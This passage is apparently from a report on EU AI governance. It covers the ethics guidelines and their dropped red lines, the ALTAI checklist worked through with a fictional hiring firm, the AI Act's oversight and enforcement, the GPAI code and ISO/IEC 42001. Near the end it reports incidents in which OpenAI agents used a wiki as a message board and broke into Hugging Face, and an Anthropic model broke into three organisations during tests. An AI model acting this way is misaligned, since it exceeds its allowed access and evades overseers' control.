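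Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that the software company SAP in effect had three seats on the group. An SAP employee held one, the lobbying association DigitalEurope held another, and the chairman, who also sat on SAP's supervisory board, held the third. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence on the grounds that they contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, one of the few civil society members, received money from technology companies.

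The group published a draft in December 2018, and more than 500 people and organisations commented on it. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the Commission official who coordinated the group, describes what followed. Some comments cancelled each other out, because one reader found the tone too gloomy and another too cheerful. Others led the group to change the text. In the draft, it had promised trustworthy AI "made in Europe", while the final version covers any AI used there. Commenters also asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Under a fairly strict rule in that section, a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

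The members had to adopt the guidelines by consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, although the group stated on the first page that members did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that pretend to be human.

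The list became weaker over successive drafts. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* mentions a leaked early version with a section of "Red Lines", uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, calls the same uses "critical concerns", and the group's members admit that they could not agree on how concerning these uses were. The final text of April 2019 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

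Metzinger blamed the industry representatives. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, who declined to answer Klöver and Fanta's questions but elsewhere called the group's work balanced. Microsoft, a DigitalEurope member, wrote in a public comment that the group had "taken the right approach" in choosing the milder word, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. The comment shows that Microsoft approved of the change, but the main evidence of who brought it about is the testimony of members who lost the argument.

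When the guidelines appeared, Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best text of its kind in the world. He used "ethics washing" to mean holding debates about ethics to delay or replace regulation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints passages in which he also called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because, he wrote, only people can be trustworthy. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

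Smuha thought the complaint about non-binding guidelines was misdirected, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. In June 2019 the same 52 people also recommended that the EU consider compulsory audits and prior oversight for AI with a significant effect on people's lives, which suggests that the group was not trying to prevent regulation. But such advice can have little effect. Two of the group's ethicists complained in 2020 that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, as Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports.

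Another member, Hasselbalch, defended the outcome on different grounds in *A human centric approach to AI*. She agreed that Europe needed to draw lines but thought that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons called for regulation rather than an ethics guideline. She considered the negotiation a success, though she wanted much less secrecy about how such groups select members and negotiate the text. The EU did later regulate scoring, banning some forms of it in the AI Act.

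Smuha also argued that consensus prevented any one camp from imposing its views. That is true of adding text, but much less so of keeping it out. A ban needed nearly everyone's acceptance, so a few determined opponents could block one. The consensus rule therefore favoured those who wanted the guidelines to forbid less, and industry would have had this advantage with far fewer than 26 seats.

Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, also threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and that only a footnote survived. Smuha confirms that the members did not divide into industry and its critics on this subject.

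### Seven requirements

The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them. In plainer words, these are:

1. **Human agency and oversight.** People can make their own decisions and step in when a system goes wrong.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is accurate and reliable, and withstands attacks.
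3. **Privacy and data governance.** The organisation protects personal data and checks the quality of all its data.
4. **Transparency.** The organisation can trace and explain decisions, and is open about the system's limits.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** The organisation considers the effects on work, democracy and the environment.
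7. **Accountability.** Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The draft had ten requirements. The group merged eight of them into four pairs, such as robustness with safety, kept the other two, and added one on society and the environment.

Forty-two countries soon adopted very similar principles at the OECD, which Smuha took as reassuring confirmation that the framework was sound. But the two texts were not independent. Several experts worked on both, the Commission took part in the OECD's group, and the OECD also adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI".

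The phrase "trustworthy AI" may have helped people agree because it is so vague. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, call it an "empty signifier", a term open enough for groups with conflicting aims to unite behind it. Lawyers could take it to mean lawful AI, ethicists ethical AI, and engineers AI that works. Stamboliev and Christiaens think the term still had a use, because it held a coalition together, but they argue that industry's demands dominated that coalition. The assessment list was meant to give the term some content.

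### From requirements to questions

The third chapter of the April guidelines contained a first version of the list. The group had hoped to test it on real systems before publishing it but had no time, so it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG* page. Participants could fill in one of two questionnaires, one for technical users and one for non-technical users, or send examples of good practice. The group also received feedback from 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies.

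Such a pilot can show which questions confuse people who want to answer them, but it provides little evidence about companies that would rather not answer, because they had no reason to volunteer. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* also warned that civil society organisations would need extra resources to take part properly.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020. The group recommends that it be completed by a team that includes developers, lawyers, buyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Before starting, the team should assess how the system affects fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that the tool covers the governance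 around a system as well as the system itself.

Most questions begin with "Did you" or "Could the AI system", and a team can answer them yes or no. They mostly concern what the organisation has done, and seldom how well the system performs. For example, the list covers whether a company monitors accuracy but sets no minimum. It covers whether independent third parties could audit the system, but not whether any has. A few questions require a specific answer, such as how long the company will provide security updates.

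The web version ends with recommendations and a radar chart showing how well users think the system meets each of the seven requirements. It doesn't issue a certificate, and the experts decline to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements.

### Two honest assessors

Suppose a company called Rowan uses the hiring software from the first section. It invites 52 of 100 applicants from group A and 31 of 100 from group B, while treating equally qualified people alike. Nadia, who manages the product, and Owen, who deals with complaints, answer the fairness questions separately. They know the same facts, and neither wants to mislead anyone.

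| The list asks | What Rowan did | Nadia's answer | Owen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" | A developer showed the team two definitions on a slide, and it chose equalised odds within ten minutes | Yes, the team saw an alternative and rejected it | No, nobody worked out what the alternative would mean for applicants |
| Did you consult "the impacted communities about the correct definition of fairness"? | Four employees with disabilities read a summary and had no objections | Yes, they belong to a group that the software might disadvantage | No, they already have jobs, and nobody asked a rejected applicant |
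| Did you consider whether the data represent the people affected? | Rowan compared its data with its applicants by sex, but not by age or ethnic origin | Yes | Only in part, so no |
| Is there "a mechanism that allows for the flagging of issues related to bias"? | The careers page gives a general email address | Yes, anyone can write to it | No, applicants don't know that software scored them |

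Nadia's chart will show a company that takes fairness seriously and Owen's will show one that has barely begun, though neither of them has lied. Each had to decide how much thought counts as considering something and whom a company must ask to have consulted a community, because the list doesn't define either.

The assessors agree on another question in the list, which is whether Rowan has a way to measure the definition of fairness it chose. Both answer yes, because every three months a developer checks whether qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in both groups. Neither has to mention that the software invites 52 people from one group and 31 from the other. A company that failed this check could also answer yes, because the question is only whether the company measures fairness.

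The wording of another question is ambiguous. It asks whether the company's definition of fairness is "commonly used and implemented in any phase of the process". Nadia might think this means that other companies use the definition, while Owen might think it means that Rowan's own developers use it.

Better questions would remove some of these differences. If the list asked how far apart the two invitation rates are, Nadia and Owen would both write 21 percentage points. They would still have to decide whether 21 is too many. The experts set no limit because one that suits hiring software would make no sense for a system that reads X-rays. Without a common limit, the number of yeses a company collects can't show whether its software is fair.

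### Answers that nobody checks

Rowan's managers can avoid the disagreement by asking only Nadia, and they can also choose what she assesses. The experts intended the list for "flexible use", so an organisation may pick the parts it finds relevant. Rowan could assess the software that ranks CVs and leave out the chatbot that turns people away before they submit a CV. Applicants might not find out, because Rowan doesn't have to publish its answers or even disclose that it used the list.

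The self-assessment list has no pass mark. Suppose a company can answer yes to every question except whether it has a procedure for safely stopping its system. This may be a minor gap for hiring software, but it would be a reason not to switch on a surgical robot. The list doesn't weight the answer, and nobody outside the company looks at it, so the company can note the gap and launch the system anyway.

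An unfavourable answer has no official consequence, but it can hurt Rowan in court. If a rejected applicant sues, a court may order Rowan to hand over the completed list. Owen's answers would show that the company knew about its weaknesses before the launch, while Nadia's would present it as a careful employer. Because looking harder for problems creates more evidence against the company, a cautious lawyer might advise Rowan to adopt Nadia's reading, or not to fill in the list at all.

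These incentives may help explain why so many similar tools go unused. In April 2025, Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, discussed the problem online with people from government, public services and industry. The resulting white paper, *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), mentions an OECD catalogue of over 1,000 tools for trustworthy AI and finds little evidence that any of them is widely used. By July 2025 the catalogue had shrunk to 939 tools, after several dropped out in a review.

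Participants gave several reasons. Companies tend to keep their existing procedures unless a law clearly requires a change or their reputation is at risk, and they feel less pressure when they never see a regulator act against a similar business. Managers don't know which tool to choose and fear it will soon be outdated. Small companies lack time and staff. Tool developers often have to guess what users need because few users take part in the design.

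RAi UK warns that a toolkit outside a company's normal procedures easily becomes a box-ticking exercise, which it compares to greenwashing. This warning is the informed opinion of people who build, study or promote such tools, not a measurement of how companies use them. But it agrees with the interviews that Deng and colleagues reviewed, in which practitioners persuaded their managers by pointing to regulation.

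### Finding problems while they are cheap

The list is still well worth the effort for a company that wants to know the answers. If six people at Rowan spend two days on it, it takes twelve person-days, and they can start right away without hiring anyone. They also know things that an auditor would take weeks to discover, such as which data the developers left out because they were in a hurry.

Timing matters even more. Suppose the question about data leads the team to notice before the launch that the training records include hardly anyone over 50. Rowan can collect more records and retrain the software. If the company finds out a year later, it must make the same repair and also decide what to do about the thousands of people it has already turned away. RAi UK's participants reported that evaluations often start too late, when changes have become expensive.

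RAi UK describes a trial that gives some idea of what such questions can achieve. Researchers from Nottingham, Oxford and Warwick gave delivery managers at Kainos, an IT company, a set of cards on 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions and possible actions. The managers used the cards in their projects and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks.

They mostly liked the cards. The cards led teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for a job at all, and holding a physical card seemed to engage people more than reading points on a board. The managers worried mainly about the extra time and how clients might react. Kainos concluded that the approach might not speed up the work but could improve the result.

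Kainos was the project's main industry partner, so it was probably more willing than most companies to use the cards. The findings also rest on what managers reported, and RAi UK describes no comparison with similar projects that didn't use them. The trial is therefore decent evidence that questions can change a team's discussions, but weak evidence that they change its software.

The cards did prompt a discussion of whether to use AI at all. RAi UK observes that toolkits rarely help a company with this decision and usually help it decide how to use AI. The European list at least raises the question, because its section on human oversight includes the power to decide not to use a system in a particular situation.

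Owen will write "no" more readily if only his colleagues read it, and the argument he then has with Nadia is probably the most useful part of the exercise. The experts' advice to use a mixed team makes such arguments more likely. But because Rowan's answers stay private, the list is nearly useless to a rejected applicant.

### Publishing the answers

The G7 countries chose the opposite arrangement for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which they agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a common set of questions, such as how they identify risks and protect their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations reported in the first year, including several signatories of the White House commitments.

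Participation is still voluntary, and each company reports on its own conduct. But because the reports are published, an employee who knows that an answer is false can alert a journalist, and a customer can compare two suppliers. Researchers could also score the reports, as Wang and colleagues scored the companies' websites. This would be easier than scoring websites, because every company answers the same questions and an evasive reply is easier to spot than a missing web page.

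Publishing the answers would make them less candid. If Rowan had to publish its answers to the European list, its lawyers and press office would read them first and cut or rewrite most of Owen's. Companies writing for the public have good reason to describe their procedures at length and their failures briefly, so twenty published reports could contain less useful information than one frank conversation at Kainos.

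Rowan could avoid much of this problem by keeping the full list private and publishing a few figures that are hard to embellish, such as the share of each group it invites and the number of complaints it receives. An applicant from group B could then see the 21-percentage-point gap, whichever assessor had filled in the form.

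## The European AI Act and its code of practice

No law requires Rowan to answer the experts' list, but from December 2027 it will have to deal with several of the same questions because hiring software falls under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Companies that offer chatbots or publish deepfakes have lighter duties to inform people, and almost no duties apply to most other software. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which other companies build into their own products.

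Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses such a system. Rowan trained its own software and uses it to choose applicants, so it is both a provider and a deployer.

### What became of the seven requirements

The legislators listed all seven requirements in the Act, but only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and create no duties. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* reproduces, calls them "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. The binding articles cover the same ground unevenly:

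| Requirement of 2019 | Main binding articles | What the articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | How much time and attention a decision needs |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Any minimum level of accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Most of privacy, which data protection law covers |
| Transparency | 12, 13, 50, 86 | Publication of source code |
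| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 27 | A definition of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None for most of it | Most effects on society, and the energy a high-risk system uses |
| Accountability | 17, 18, 73, 99 | Compensation for people harmed |

Apart from Article 50, on informing people, and Article 99, on fines, all of these apply only to high-risk systems.

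The legislators relied on other laws instead of choosing a definition of fairness. Article 10 requires a provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take steps against them. Rowan will therefore have to look for the cause of the gap between its two groups of applicants, but a court would have to decide under discrimination law whether that gap is acceptable. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This will make it easier for Rowan, which had never compared its records with its applicants by ethnic origin, to look for the cause.

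Environmental well-being fared worst. Article 95, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves it to voluntary codes of conduct. The few duties elsewhere are narrow. An employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and the provider of a general-purpose model must record how much energy the model consumes. The Commission has also asked for technical standards on energy use, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports in *Energy and resource efficiency* that nobody has delivered them, so there are no detailed requirements yet. Although no court could enforce a duty "to benefit all human beings", in the recital's words, vagueness can't explain the omission, because an inspector can measure energy use with a meter.

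The experts had included redress under accountability. A rejected applicant will be able to complain to an authority and ask Rowan to explain the software's role in the decision, but the Act gives her no right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law but withdrew it in 2025.

### Human oversight, from guideline to Article 14

The expert group had described three degrees of human control. A person might approve every decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or only decide when to use it. The group let each organisation choose, but advised more testing where there was less oversight.

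The Commission's 2021 draft law made human oversight a duty of providers, but *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft put little emphasis on the responsibilities of the overseers themselves. Article 26 of the final Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The final text, in European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can do five things:

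- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the human tendency to trust such systems too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

This is more precise than "human agency", because an inspector can check whether a stop button exists and works. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if EU or national legislators consider this rule disproportionate, they can waive it for the police, border control and asylum authorities, whose false matches can do the most damage.

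For everything else, the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a great deal to judgement. Rowan could show its recruiters the reasons for each score, give them a button and the authority to overrule it, and train them not to trust software too much. If it allowed them only 30 seconds per applicant, the pace of the insurer's doctor who signed 960 refusals a day, it could still claim to have provided all five abilities, and a critic could reply that no one can use them in that time. Neither article sets a minimum review time or specifies how often an attentive person would be expected to disagree.

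The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. A standard on oversight could make the duty testable, for instance by requiring the insurer's test with fictional files. Somebody would still have to decide whether spotting eight in ten of those files is enough. AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, has published its own guideline on Article 14, which may help companies prepare but can't replace a common European measure.

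### Self-assessment with a file and a fine

Someone has to confirm that a high-risk system meets these requirements before it goes on the market. For seven of the Act's eight groups of high-risk uses, including hiring, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to do this itself, under a procedure called internal control. For the eighth, biometrics, the provider may use this procedure only if it has applied the relevant European standards, as VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, explains. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an assessment by an outside body.

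Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps for internal control. Rowan checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the software, complies with Article 17. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems. Then it verifies that its development process matches the documentation. An outside body would examine much the same material, but under the European Commission's *Annex VII* it would also monitor the quality management system afterwards.

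Nadia could still answer the questions and Owen could still handle complaints, but Rowan could no longer note a gap and launch anyway, as it could with the experts' list. Under the Act, it must first close the gap, sign a declaration that the software complies and enter it in an EU database. It must also keep the documentation for ten years. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can demand the documents and, under certain conditions, the training data and source code. It can also overrule Nadia if she read a requirement too generously, and it can order Rowan to withdraw the software.

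Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and those for banned practices €35 million or 7%, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Whether these fines deter a company depends on how likely it is to be inspected. Suppose proper testing would cost Rowan €100,000. If Rowan expected the full €15 million fine for skipping the tests, testing would save money if the chance of being caught exceeded 1 in 150. But authorities rarely impose the maximum. If Rowan expected a fine of €500,000, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 5 for testing to save money.

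The odds of enforcement look poor in much of Europe. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for market surveillance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports this figure from a European Parliament briefing.

The legislators relied on internal control because they thought the bodies that certify products had too little experience with the risks of AI to take a larger role at first. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more uses without a new law. Until it does, an applicant whom Rowan rejects depends on Rowan's check on itself and on an authority that may never examine the file.

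### Who writes the standards

Engineers can't test a product against words like "appropriate", so European product law relies on harmonised standards for the detail. The Commission requests these from a European standards organisation and, if satisfied, lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Certification to an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't by itself create this presumption.

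A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies, is responsible for the AI standards. Experts from companies, universities, authorities and associations write the drafts, and the national bodies vote on them. The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and their delay became the main argument for postponing the high-risk rules. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to link the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the legislators preferred fixed dates.

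The main objection came from Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who argued in 2021 that the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. For example, a standard on bias might require companies to report error rates for each group but not the share of each group they invite. Rowan would then report equal error rates and receive the presumption of conformity without disclosing the 21-point gap. The standards committee would have chosen equalised odds over demographic parity for 450 million people through what looked like a technical rule about measurement.

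Companies have an advantage in such a committee because the meetings go on for years. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend them all, but a group representing rejected job applicants can't. The EU helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote at the end.

Defenders of the system reasonably reply that parliaments can't write test procedures for software, and that most people with the expertise to do so work for companies. A committee can fill in the Act's details but can't change the Act. The Commission can refuse to list a poor standard, or can write common specifications of its own, and a provider that dislikes a standard can prove compliance in another way. Public access to standards has also improved. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing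 harmonised standards, which the standards bodies normally sell.

The answer is convincing for goals such as resistance to hacking, where companies and the public mostly want the same result. It is weaker for fairness, because the Commission can only correct a value choice that it notices. The committee could avoid the choice by requiring companies to report both figures and letting courts decide which gaps are unlawful. Such a standard would give rejected applicants more evidence, so some companies would have a reason to vote against it in their national bodies.

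### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are even less specific. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The details are in a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code (World Internet Conference, 2025). *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Hill, 2025). The drafters didn't need their consent, whereas the 52 experts of 2018 had tried to agree on every page. A few opponents therefore couldn't get a rule removed, as they had with Metzinger's red lines. A company that disliked the code could instead refuse to sign it.

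The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and is more exact than the Act in places. For example, Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, and two days if an incident has severely disrupted critical infrastructure.

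Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The current list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta joined the White House accord, which no one could enforce, but refused to sign the European code, which a regulator would use to judge it. Neither Nvidia nor any of the large Chinese developers is on the list. Only three of the six companies in the White House accord have accepted the whole European code.

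Refusing the code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures point by point with those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission checks signatories mainly on whether they follow the code. Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But a signatory that breaks the Act is still liable.

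A signatory may withdraw from the European code at any time, as with most voluntary pledges, but it must still explain to the Commission how it complies with the law. A company that left the 2023 White House commitments would have had no further obligation to anyone under them.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It gave providers of hiring and credit software 16 more months. It also added two bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. With these changes, which European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises, the timetable is as follows:

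| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as unfair scoring of people | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2027 |
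| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the seven requirements, do not bind anyone yet. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but that is true of general-purpose models at most. The delay in applying Articles 9 to 15 may have lasting effects, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. If Rowan launches its software in November 2027 and then leaves the design unchanged, it may never have to go through internal control.

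### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose models. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 by 2030.

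The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

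Wang and colleagues could score companies on the White House commitments only from what the companies chose to publish. The AI Office can request unpublished information and fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Outsiders gain less, because the replies aren't public. In September, for instance, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

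The main test so far concerns break-ins over the summer by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and by an Anthropic model at three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In November it asked further questions about the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

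On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not announced any fine under these powers.

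The Act may not cover the break-ins. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Legal experts raised this doubt in October. The Commission's best argument is in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. On that reading, letting an agent escape during a test could show that a company had assessed its risks badly, even if the Act doesn't regulate the test itself. The companies could answer that a duty attached to products on the market shouldn't cover earlier laboratory work. If the Commission fines them, they can make that argument in the EU's courts.

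The Commission also has options other than a fine. Before ordering a company to change its conduct, it can hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments. OpenAI, for example, might promise to test its agents only on machines with no internet connection, and the Commission could make that promise binding.

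## ISO/IEC 42001 and other voluntary certificates

Under the AI Act, Rowan may assess its own hiring software, but it can also pay an outsider to check how it manages AI. The best-known option is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international management system standard published in December 2023. Any kind of organisation can seek certification. Bahrain's Council of Representatives, the lower house of its parliament, obtained it, according to SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026).

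### How countries agree on a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are associations of national standards bodies. Their members write standards in technical committees, as ISO (2025) explains in the foreword to a companion standard. In SC 42, the committee for AI, each participating country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

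ISO treats a text as agreed by consensus when no important group sustains its opposition on a substantial point, so consensus doesn't require unanimity. In the formal ballot that follows, at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The second rule is usually stricter. If the only voters are 30 participating countries, eight can block the standard. A much smaller minority could keep a sentence out of the European expert group's guidelines.

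SC 42 also had an easier question to settle because, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out, the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and law. Two countries with opposite views on face recognition could therefore both vote for a rule that companies must assess its effects.

### What the standard requires

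An organisation must first decide which of its activities the management system will cover. It must also establish its role, for instance whether it provides, produces or uses AI, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then assesses its risks and, if a system could seriously affect individuals or society, the impact on them. It trains its staff, carries out its plans, audits itself, corrects the faults it finds and repeats the cycle.

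An annex lists controls that the organisation can choose from. *LAAF* (2026) summarises them as covering policy, roles, impact assessments, data, transparency, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. The organisation records which controls it uses, and why it has left out any others, in a "statement of applicability". The standard sets no maximum error rate and does not define fairness.

### From application to surveillance visit

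Certifiers follow one set of rules for all management systems and a second set for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces much of both in its checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

If Rowan applies, it first states the scope it wants, such as "development and use of software that ranks job applicants". It must also disclose whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier works out how many days the audit needs and names the auditors, and Rowan may object to any of them if it has a valid reason.

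In stage 1, the auditors read Rowan's documents to see how the system is designed and whether the company is ready. Rowan may ask to withhold some material, such as its source code. The certifier then has to decide whether it can audit properly without that material. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until Rowan grants access.

Stage 2 tests whether Rowan does what its documents describe. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. If they find that a developer skipped one of four fairness tests, they might record a minor nonconformity, and Rowan would only need an acceptable plan to correct it. If no one had ever run the tests, they would probably record a major nonconformity. Rowan would then have to correct it, and the certifier would have to verify the correction. If that took more than six months, the auditors would repeat stage 2.

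Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full audit in the third. The certifier can suspend the certificate if Rowan seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, and withdraw it if Rowan doesn't fix the problem.

Outsiders see very little of this. Anyone can ask the certifier whether Rowan's certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report is confidential. A rejected applicant can complain to the certifier, which must consider whether Rowan's management system works. She could learn the outcome of her complaint, but she, Rowan and the certifier decide together how much of it to make public.

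### Who checks the certifiers

Anyone can sell AI audits, and ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* mentions fears of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. The main protection is accreditation, in which national accreditors such as NABCB, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the American ANAB examine a certifier's procedures and then watch its auditors at work.

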